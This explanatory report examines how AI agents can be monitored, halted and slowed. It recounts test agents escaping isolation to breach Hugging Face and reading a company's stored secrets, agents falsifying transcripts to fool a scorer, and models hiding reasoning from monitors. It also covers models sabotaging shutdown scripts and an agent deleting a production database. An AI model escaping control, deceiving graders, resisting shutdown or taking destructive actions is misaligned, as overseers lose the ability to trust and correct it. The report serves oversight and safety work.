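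Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. The discovery came four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and nine days after the agents first got data out of its servers.

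OpenAI had received several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet | Agents kept doing both in June |
| June 27 | A security tool detected unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Heavy use by agents had knocked out the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
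| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

None of these warnings relied on an agent's honesty. On June 27 the trigger worked, and the weak point was the decision that followed. The staff who responded learned about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of it, or of its importance, in early July.

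### What would a trigger have had to measure?

Test scores would have been a poor trigger. A pass on one of the 198 unsolved tasks should have looked suspicious, but agents submit their answers at the end of a run, and these agents attacked Hugging Face before submitting.

The number of messages between agents would have been a much better trigger. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, so engineers could have set a limit of zero in advance. In the first three hours of the main message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. Engineers would have had trouble knowing where to look, though, because the messages sat in a service that existed for another purpose.

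Connections to unapproved websites would also have worked as a trigger. The agents reached a public web page just after midnight on July 8 and first got data out of a Hugging Face server about 76 hours later, early on July 11. A halt at the first connection would have come well before that, whereas an airliner's crew may have only three seconds to act. But the package service had legitimate reasons to contact outside sites, so the trigger would have needed a list of approved destinations, not just a count of connections.

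Another option was to monitor the agents' reasoning. Current models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a second model can read these for signs of trouble. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate in hindsight, but the claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

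OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. In June the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. The new rule makes stopping the default, much as an exchange does, but it would interrupt a lot of legitimate research if there were many false alarms.

A monitor that reads transcripts also depends on their accuracy. METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed. All the falsified entries it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR notes that more thorough tampering would be harder to detect. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received.

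METR found that the agents' deception was aimed at the automated scorer, with only rare, weak signs of an effort to hide from people. This matters for judging the agents' motives but does little to make a trigger more reliable, because a monitor that reads a falsified transcript gets the same false entry whoever the intended target was.

The investigators faced a version of this problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), too long for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyze them. In one case, Sol's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of Sol wrote that the first might have overstated the concern. METR caught no outright lies but said it could not rule them out.

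### Cheating rates and tests that agents recognize

The July agents were not unusual in cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested five leading models on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is the simplest way to monitor it, and that method mostly failed in this test.

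If models differ in how often they cheat, a threshold that suits one may not suit another. Suppose one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 60%. A breaker that halts a company's agents whenever more than 5% of a day's runs involve cheating would almost never trip with the first model and would trip every day with the second. A company that changed models would have to set the threshold again.

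A low rate in a test may also mean that the model recognized the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often recognize tests too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Models can recognize a test from unrealistic data or tool responses.

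Aircraft designers don't have this problem, because a wing stalls at the same angle on a test flight as it does with passengers aboard. For an agent, the result of a test is a mixture:

rate seen in tests = (a × rate when it suspects a test) + ((1 − a) × rate when it does not)

Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96% of test runs, and breaks the rules in 0.1% of those runs and 5% of the rest. The measured rate of rule-breaking is then about 0.3%. If the agent never suspects a test when it works for customers, the real rate is 5%, about 17 times higher. A company that used the test result to set its alarm thresholds or number of reviewers would be badly unprepared.

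The two rates in this example are invented, and the 96% figure isn't enough to work out how far apart the real rates are for Mythos 5.2. A model may mention the possibility of a test and then behave exactly as it would have anyway. Developers can check by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. But if the model mentions a test in 96% of runs, only 40 of 1,000 runs would be in the second group, and in some of those it might suspect a test without writing it down.

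Suspicion of being tested could also do harm outside tests. An agent that mistakes a real company's server for part of a simulation may be careless with it.

### How far can monitors rely on an agent's reasoning?

The July attack gives some reason for optimism about monitors that read agents' reasoning. Although the agents intended to deceive the scorer and recognized that they were breaking the rules, they explained their plans plainly in their chains of thought.

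METR isn't sure why the agents didn't alter their reasoning. One possible reason it gives is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the models may never have learned that anyone grades their reasoning. If so, developers could easily lose this advantage by penalizing incriminating reasoning, which would reward models for leaving it out, just as training rewards cheats that succeed.

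Other evidence suggests that the advantage is already shrinking. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Its May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

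*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes an AISI test of how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. The researchers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes. In other tests, recent models were generally better than earlier ones at hiding things from monitors, including when researchers instructed them to. AISI did not measure how common such behavior is in ordinary use.

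The Stack reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra also describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought, based on the company's own tests. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called chain-of-thought monitoring a core part of the company's strategy and said it had no good substitute.

Math problems are only a rough guide to how much harmful planning a model could do without writing it down. But if the limit is around 40 minutes of human work, a monitor that reads reasoning should still catch an effort as large as the July attack, which took days and relied on thousands of written messages. It would be less reliable against a single wrong payment, which takes almost no planning. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

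Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raises the possibility that models might become safer even as they become harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that, in new tests after the incident, its models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products, both of which the July agents lacked.

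Alarms become harder to believe as harmful runs become rarer. In the earlier example of a million runs a day, the monitor raised 9 or 10 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day. If harmful runs became 100 times rarer, the false alarms would continue at the same rate, but a true one would come only about every ten days. Staff who had seen 100,000 false alarms in a row might well let the next flagged run continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June after a correct alarm.

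### Signals that depend least on the agent

A signal is hard for an agent to corrupt if someone else produces it and stores it where the agent has no access. Three kinds are already common:

| Signal | Who keeps the record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network log | The company's network equipment | A connection to an unapproved site | Harm done through an approved site |
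| Account balance | The bank | Spending that the agent did not report | Harm that costs the account nothing |
| Report from an outsider | A customer or other victim | Harm that nobody thought to measure | Harm that the victim has not noticed |

Network logs are less reliable as an independent check when an agent can gain access to the tools that produce them. On July 19 the security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents inside OpenAI's network had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, so the agents had nearly three hours in which they could have tried to interfere with the tool, though OpenAI does not report that they did. A company can reduce this risk by sending copies of its logs to a separate system whose passwords are not stored anywhere on the agents' network.

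In 2026, agents in an AISI hacking test acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and, before resuming them, added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The two changes support each other. If an agent may contact only ten sites, a monitor can raise an alarm when it tries to reach any other site, without having to judge what the agent intended.

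An account balance is most useful in comparison with the agent's own report:

discrepancy = fall in the account balance − spending that the agent reported

Suppose a purchasing agent reports payments of $4,000 in a day, but the account balance has fallen by $9,000. The gap between the two figures is a good trigger because, apart from fees and pending payments, it should be close to zero whenever the agent is honest and competent. It works whether the agent lied, made a mistake or lost part of its log. A company can check emails the same way, by comparing the agent's list of sent messages with the mail server's. Both checks would miss an agent that truthfully reports paying a fraudulent invoice.

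Outsiders can notice harm that no one inside the company is looking for, but they may not know whom to tell. Hugging Face shut out its attackers about two days after they first got data from its servers, which is fast for this kind of harm. But it could protect only its own systems, and OpenAI, which could stop the agents, did not learn of its role for another week. Hugging Face had found the network name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had the stolen credentials, but the companies did not compare evidence until July 20. If they had done so on July 13, OpenAI could have stopped the tests six days earlier, before agents broke further into its own network on July 19.

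## Can AI agents be stopped safely, and which ways of halting hold up?

When OpenAI's staff stopped the July tests, no customers were relying on the agents. Many other agents do work that people depend on, so stopping them can cause harm. A halt works only if the system can reach a safe state (condition 5) and someone controls every channel through which it acts (condition 6).

### Stopping an agent halfway

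A halted stock market keeps its order book (the list of waiting buy and sell orders), so trading can resume from there. Some agents can stop just as cleanly. If a company halts an agent that is drafting a report, the draft stays on the disk and a person can finish it.

Halting an agent is riskier while it is changing a database. Suppose an agent moves $500 between two accounts by subtracting it from the first and then adding it to the second. If the agent is halted between the two steps, the $500 is in neither account. Databases can prevent this with transactions, which group changes so that either all take effect or none does. A halt mid-transfer then leaves both accounts as they were.

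But a transaction normally covers one database, while an agent's task often involves several services. To cancel an order, an agent might mark it as canceled, ask the bank for a refund and email the customer. If the agent stops after the first step, the customer gets no goods, refund or explanation. No single system can reverse all three steps. Perez notes that many agents already in use lack rollback, the ability to return a system to its earlier state.

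Stopping partway through a long change causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent is converting 10,000 customer records to a new format and stops after 6,000. A billing program that reads only one format will fail on records in the other. Engineers can make the halt safe by having the program read both formats until the conversion is complete.

An agent that runs a service is more like an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. If a hospital halts an agent that assigns beds, patients keep arriving. The hospital needs a simpler fallback, just as an Airbus's flight controls fall back from normal law to alternate law. The fallback could be an older model, a program with fixed rules, or staff with a phone and a spreadsheet.

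A good fallback also lets a company act on weaker evidence. Halting does less harm than carrying on if

p × h × T > c + (d × T)

where p is the chance that the alarm is right, h the harm per hour that the agent would then do, T the hours until someone fixes the problem, c the one-off cost of half-finished work, and d the hourly cost of losing the service.

Suppose a faulty booking agent would do $50,000 of harm an hour and takes five hours to repair. Cleaning up half-finished bookings costs $5,000, and the company loses $10,000 for every hour without bookings. Halting therefore costs $55,000 and prevents $250,000 of harm if the alarm is right, so it pays only if the alarm is more than 22% likely to be right. If a simpler program can handle most bookings and cut the hourly loss to $2,000, halting costs only $15,000 and the threshold drops to 6%. In the earlier example of false alarms, alarms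 from two independent checks were right 8% of the time, so a company with that monitor should halt this agent only if it has the simpler program to fall back on.

### Four kinds of stop

Perez compares AI agents with three older machines that people have learned to stop: the escalator, the chemical plant and the railway.

Even the simplest kind of stop may go unused. On an escalator, the danger is visible, anyone can press the red button, and stopping is usually safe. Yet when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area subway station in February 2026, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

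Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the explosion or leak that the stop was meant to prevent, because the running process controls heat and pressure. Trained operators or automatic systems therefore shut the plant down in a fixed sequence. An agent that has canceled a customer's order but not yet issued the refund needs a similar shutdown sequence.

Attackers can target the shutdown system itself. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Likewise, an attacker who gained control of a company's kill switch for its agents could take the company's services offline without breaking into anything else.

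On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it unless someone warns the second driver. A stopped train also has to be kept from rolling. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train full of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The hand brakes alone could not hold it, and the air brakes needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and killed 47 people.

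The parked train was not in a safe state, because it depended on a machine that someone else had good reason to turn off. Halting an agent can cause a similar problem. If a company stops a misbehaving agent that also deleted old log files every night, the logs might fill the disk a week later and stop the customer database from working.

AI agents combine these difficulties, and Perez adds that control over them is divided. A developer can withdraw the model, the company using the agent can close its accounts, and a cloud provider can cut off its servers, but each step may stop only part of the activity. If an agent has already scheduled 500 emails with an outside mail service, withdrawing the model will not cancel them. Unlike a train or chemical reactor, an agent may also resist being stopped.

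Aviation offers a useful model for stopping many machines at once. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air complete their next planned landing. A company can similarly stop giving its agents new tasks and let them finish their current ones. This works well when half-finished work is the main danger, but badly when an agent is leaking data. The FAA also required specified fixes to every aircraft before it could fly again.

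### Would a market-wide breaker work on AI?

In the conference slides *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) gives three reasons why kill switches may not work for AI in finance. Firms depend on AI, so switching it off might cause more disruption than leaving it on. Many AI systems interact across institutions. An AI system may also anticipate the shutdown and adapt to it.

The slides offer no data for these points. The first would apply to a bank that uses AI to approve payments, because halting the AI would also halt the payments. Danielsson expects this dependence to grow whatever managers intend, because AI saves money and people come to trust it after it does simple tasks well. Automation may also eliminate junior jobs in risk and operations, which would weaken oversight over time. Few staff may still know how to do the work if a bank needs them to take over from the AI.

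The flash crash of 2010, when separate pauses at many firms left the market without buyers, supports Danielsson's second point, and the magnet effect is a version of the third. But Danielsson also describes a case where anticipation helps. If a central bank promised to step in automatically when prices fell by a set amount, trading systems that knew this would have no reason to coordinate on strategies that pay off only after a larger fall. The effect of anticipation therefore depends on whether the trigger traps sellers, which gives them a reason to hurry, or promises support, which can give them a reason to wait.

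Paul Scharre points out in *Army of None* that no referee can halt both sides in a war. An exchange can stop every trader at once, but a navy that switches off its automatic defenses still faces the enemy's missiles. Companies that use agents against hackers have the same problem. Hugging Face's security team used its own agents to detect and stop the July attack, according to an OpenAI statement that Perez quotes, so an order halting every agent at the company would have helped the attackers.

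In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) is more open to market-wide halts. Trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but Breeden warns that this could change quickly. If many agents react to the same event in the same way, they could make a sell-off worse. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate this herding. Breeden says the work could explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

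This proposal avoids much of Danielsson's objection if the breaker stops trading but leaves the AI systems running. A bank's AI could keep checking payments for fraud while the stock market was closed. The exchanges could halt all traders at once, and the order book would still provide a safe state.

A trading circuit breaker can't stop everything AI might do in a financial crisis. Danielsson expects an AI system that decides to run for safety to sell, call in loans and withdraw funding as fast as possible, so that a crisis takes minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. A trading halt would block only the sales. Blocking withdrawals as well could leave healthy firms unable to pay their bills.

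### From one account to a data center

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts ways of halting AI by where they act, from the chips that run a model to the networks and software through which it acts. The owner at each level has the technical ability to carry out a halt, but may not be the model's developer. Each level allows both narrow halts, such as disconnecting one chip, and broad ones, such as disconnecting an entire data center.

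The table applies this idea to agents:

| What the halt cuts off | Who can do it | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's account | The company using the agent | The agent's unfinished tasks |
| One customer's access to a model | The model's developer | The customer's other agents |
| One network address | The network operator | Anyone else using that address |
| A model, for all users | The developer | Everyone who relies on that model |
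| A data center | Its operator | Every other service that runs there |

The narrowest halt does the least damage, but using it requires knowing where the harm comes from. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend asking which intervention would end the incident with the least disruption, who owns that intervention, how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. On July 13, Hugging Face could not have identified who owned the intervention, because it did not know that its attackers were OpenAI's agents.

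When an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping it may take a combination of broader halts and more coordination. For example, if investigators know only that an agent is running somewhere in a data center that serves 2,000 companies, shutting down the whole building would stop the agent but also interrupt the other companies' work. If the agent has already copied itself to a second data center, the shutdown would cause the same disruption without ending the incident.

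When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the developer cannot turn those copies off. Breeden estimated that these open models may lag the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months. Anyone trying to halt an agent built on an open model has to do so through the accounts, networks or computers it uses.

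### Do agents resist being stopped?

In the largest experiment on this question, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran 13 models through more than 100,000 trials in 2025. The models worked through simple problems on a computer due to shut down before they finished, and they could interfere with the shutdown, for instance by changing the shutdown script. Perez reports that some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow it.

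That figure is the highest rate in the study, not the average. The models that sabotaged the shutdown included Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The results for different wordings may be more lasting. Most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved from the user's message to the system prompt, which is supposed to carry more authority. A company therefore cannot rely on an instruction in the system prompt to make an agent accept a halt.

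The experiment forced models to choose between finishing the task and allowing the shutdown, a conflict that may be rare in ordinary work. Models also often suspect they are being tested, and nobody knows how often agents resist shutdown in normal use. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a study that Perez cites, used realistic scenarios that did not force this conflict and found resistance to shutdown at a rate of about 16%, compared with 26% for avoiding effort. Even 16% would be far too high for a company with only one way to stop its agents.

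Perez also explains why a halt can work even if the model resists. A model only produces text, including requests such as "send this email" or "change this file". Ordinary software carries out these requests, using passwords and digital keys that the company controls. In Schlatter's experiment, the models succeeded in resisting shutdown because they could reach the shutdown mechanism. If a company cancels an agent's password on a server that the agent cannot access, the agent's requests will fail even if it keeps sending them.

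Agents can also stop too readily. In another case Perez describes, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. A stop command needs reliable proof of who sent it, and if a display name can fool the agent, something other than the agent should check that proof.

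### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to halt two models already in use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models.

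The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains. It therefore withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios report cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, too little time to build a nationality check.

The government was responding to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government did not publish the order or disclose a specific national-security finding, so outsiders could not judge whether the halt was justified. An exchange's circuit breaker avoids such disputes because its threshold is published in advance.

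The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by June 26, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on July 1. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a classifier, a program that sorts requests, to block the demonstrated method. This narrow restriction replaced a broad halt that had lasted almost three weeks. Fable 5 had used similar restrictions from the start, with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

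The halt cut off access, but it was an easy case. Anthropic ran the models itself and cooperated, although it disagreed with the order. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model after a year, when hospitals and banks had built services on it, would be much more disruptive.

### What the law requires

Few laws set rules for stopping an AI system that is already running. Perez reviewed 40 sets of rules and standards for AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation.

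Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied this requirement to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to 16 months. Perez points out that Article 14 does not settle who may order a halt or on what evidence, and gives no public authority the power to press the button.

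The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is still a bill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, and it was before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in January.

The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. Under a July 13 draft, the department would also have to consider graduated measures, including moving work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A company could appeal an order but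 would have to obey it during the appeal.

The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. It also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this threshold would exclude a new model like Fable 5 for the rest of its first year, although the draft lets the department revise the definitions. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so the department might not learn of a fast-moving one until it was over.

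California has not gone beyond recommendations. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving the kill-switch idea from a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Five days later, he named four outside experts to advise on the work (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

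The resulting recommendations, released in November, would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Frazier warned in October, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

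### Halts that hold up

The most dependable way to stop an agent is to revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys it needs to use other systems. This works without the agent's cooperation or an explanation of its behavior. A purchasing agent that loses access to the payment system can't buy anything, whether it is malicious, confused or following a hacker's instructions.

To stop an agent by revoking its credentials, a company needs a complete list of them and a way to revoke them that the agent can't reach. An agent that has stolen a second password can continue after losing the first. The agents that read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's network would have had many to try. Some digital keys keep working until they expire, because the service that accepts them never checks whether the issuer has canceled them. Revocation also doesn't recall messages or payments that the agent has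 already sent.

A company whose agent runs a service also needs a fallback that it has tested. For example, a retailer could replace its refund agent for one hour every month with a fixed rule that approves refunds under $50 and sends the rest to staff. The retailer would learn whether the rule still works and whether staff can keep up, and staff would get regular practice. Breeden asked whether key financial firms should likewise have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild core systems quickly from scratch. A backup that runs on the same model as the agent would not help if that model was the problem.

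The fallback also lets the retailer withdraw the agent's permission to issue refunds while the agent continues to answer questions about delivery. The retailer would need to set up separate permissions for the two jobs beforehand. Anthropic could not set up separate permissions by nationality in the 90 minutes it had.

A lease is a permission that expires unless someone renews it, so it works even when nobody can send a stop command. British railways used a similar principle. Perez notes that the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book told drivers who ran over a warning explosive on the track to stop, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Many chemical plants are also designed so that losing power or signal moves the process toward a safe state.

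For an agent, a lease could be a digital key that expires after 15 minutes. A separate system would issue a new key only if the agent was still supposed to be running and no serious alarm was open. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents together took 20 harmful actions an hour. If renewals stopped, they could take at most about five more before their keys expired.

Shorter leases limit the harm further but cause more accidental halts. With 15-minute leases, 1,000 agents need 96,000 renewals a day. If one renewal in 10,000 fails, about ten agents a day will stop needlessly. Letting each agent try twice before its key expires would cut this to roughly one accidental halt every three years, provided the failures are independent. If the renewal system itself went down, the failures would not be independent, and all 1,000 agents would stop within 15 minutes. If those agents assign hospital beds,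 the fallback should also start when their keys expire.

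## Does slowing AI agents down help when nobody can measure the harm?

Pacing limits an agent before anyone suspects it, whereas people revoke credentials only once they have a reason to. A mail server that accepts twenty messages an hour from each agent slows fraudulent and honest agents equally, without anyone having to define or detect fraud. Like other limits fixed in advance, pacing needs no trigger or signal, but it requires control over every channel (condition 6).

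### How much a lower speed saves

In the earlier example, 1,000 agents each took 20 actions an hour, one action in a thousand was harmful, and the company noticed after four days. By then the agents had taken 1,920 harmful actions. A cap of two actions an hour per agent would have reduced that to 192.

The cap helps because slower agents do less harm before someone notices the problem, and the time it takes to notice usually doesn't depend on the number of actions. For example, a customer who checks her bank statement on Fridays will find a wrong payment on Friday whether the agent has made five of them or fifty. The cap doesn't make any single action safer, so if nobody ever noticed the problem, the agents would finish the same work in 40 days instead of four and do the same amount of harm.

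Slowing agents down also helps audits if the number of reviewers stays the same. Reviewers who check 200 actions an hour see 1% of the work at full speed and 10% at one-tenth speed. At either speed, they find the first harmful action after five hours on average, but by then the agents have taken 100 harmful actions at full speed and 10 at one-tenth speed.

A company can cancel the gain by running more agents. With 10,000 agents at two actions an hour each, the total is back to 1,920. The cap therefore has to cover all the agents' actions together. A service can set it per owner, allowing a company at most 2,000 actions an hour however many agents it runs, or per resource, allowing at most 2,000 changes an hour to a database from all agents.

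In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents that posted on their main message board averaged seven or eight messages an hour each during its first three hours. A limit of twenty messages an hour per agent would have stopped none of them, but a limit on the package service that carried the messages could have.

On Moltbook, which averages 88 agents per identified person, a limit of 20 actions an hour per agent would allow the average owner 1,760 actions an hour. A cap per owner would avoid this, but it requires knowing who owns each agent. Reid and colleagues suggest tying each agent to a verified person, though they note that the usual checks against duplicate accounts, such as a phone number or credit card, are hard to scale. A cap per resource works without knowing the owners, but one user can use up everyone's allowance. A service could combine the two by giving each verified owner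 a share of the total and leaving a small remainder for everyone else.

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Stock exchanges are a precedent for slowing software down on purpose. The exchange IEX delays incoming and outgoing messages by 350 microseconds by sending them along a longer physical path, according to an SEC order in the Federal Register (2020). The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in June 2016 over the objections of Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS. Critics argued that the delay broke the SEC's rule against intentionally delaying prices, according to Fortune (2016).

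The delay protects orders whose price follows the market. Suppose an investor asks IEX to keep a buy order one cent below the best bid on any exchange. The best bid is $10.00, so the order waits at $9.99. When the best bid falls to $9.95, the order should move to $9.94. Without the delay, a trader with faster data could sell to the investor at $9.99, four cents above the new best bid, before IEX repriced the order. The delay holds up the trader's order while IEX, which receives other exchanges' prices without the delay, reprices the investor's order.

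IEX also uses a formula to predict when a price is about to change. In September 2019, the formula was predicting a change for an average of 1.64 seconds per stock per day, yet 33.7% of the orders ready to trade immediately arrived during those moments. IEX took this as evidence that fast traders were targeting outdated prices. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, disputed that the data showed this.

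*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed a more radical change, the frequent batch auction. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, so the first to arrive wins. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trades them all at one price. Traders who react to the same news within that interval compete on price instead of speed.

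A small speed advantage then rarely matters. If one trader is three milliseconds faster than another, only news that arrives in the last three milliseconds of an interval reaches the auction through the faster trader alone. The chance of this is

speed advantage ÷ length of the interval

or 3% for an interval of a tenth of a second and 0.3% for a full second.

Neither design gives people time to think. IEX could choose 350 microseconds because it knew that its own computers had to update some prices in that time. A person who needs five minutes to check an agent's payment needs more than 850,000 times as long. Exchanges' speed bumps are therefore weak evidence that delays would help people supervise agents.

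Batching would transfer well to agents that race one another. Suppose many agents try to book the same few restaurant tables. If the booking site serves requests in the order they arrive, a developer has a reason to remove a safety check that takes two seconds. If the site collects requests for a minute and then draws lots, the check doesn't lower the agent's chance of getting a table. Developers could still leave the check out, but they would have one less reason to.

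### Fees, delays and holding periods

A simple way to slow agents down is to cap how often they can act. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on actions, tool calls and total resource use, for each agent or for a group working together, but they say choosing the thresholds is "non-trivial".

A fee on each action discourages high volume without forbidding it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tiny taxes on transactions between agents, modeled on proposed taxes to curb rapid financial trading. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends 50 offers in a negotiation pays five cents, while one that floods a market with a million messages pays $1,000. But the fee wouldn't deter a thief who needs only one message to steal a million dollars, since that message costs a tenth of a cent.

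Fees can also rise with the burden an agent puts on others. In one of their examples, agents share a database, and an agent pays more to add text that mostly repeats existing text, because the clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Setting this fee brings back the measurement problem, because it requires estimating how useful the new text is, and some repetition is valuable.

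A mandatory delay puts time between an agent's decision and its effect. Reid and colleagues propose such delays to slow feedback loops, such as when shopping agents all switch to the cheapest energy retailer and drive up its price. If each switch took effect the next day, ten rounds would take ten days, and the retailers or a regulator could step in. The agents might still all switch together, so the delay would slow the price swings without necessarily making them smaller.

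Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period for purchases, during which the owner of either agent can cancel. Both agents would first confirm the terms in a fixed format, so that a person has something short to read. If nobody reads it, the delay only postpones a bad purchase.

Holding periods are most valuable for actions that nobody could otherwise undo. In April 2026, a coding agent built with Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment at PocketOS, a car rental software company. When its credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. That single request destroyed the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour crisis, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026).

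A cap of one action an hour would not have stopped the deletion. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* that Railway later recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Under such a policy, the agent's request marks the data for deletion, and the provider keeps it for two more days.

Keeping deleted data for two days can save a live database, because customers notice within minutes that it is gone, but not old tax records that nobody opens until an audit. The agent must also be unable to shorten this holding period, or it could permanently delete the data right away.

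### How many approvals can a person review?

An approval queue holds each action until a person allows it. Breeden has doubted that people can approve every action. The 1,000 agents in the example produce 480,000 actions a day. A person who spends one minute on each approval can handle 480 in eight hours, so the company would need 1,000 reviewers, one for every agent.

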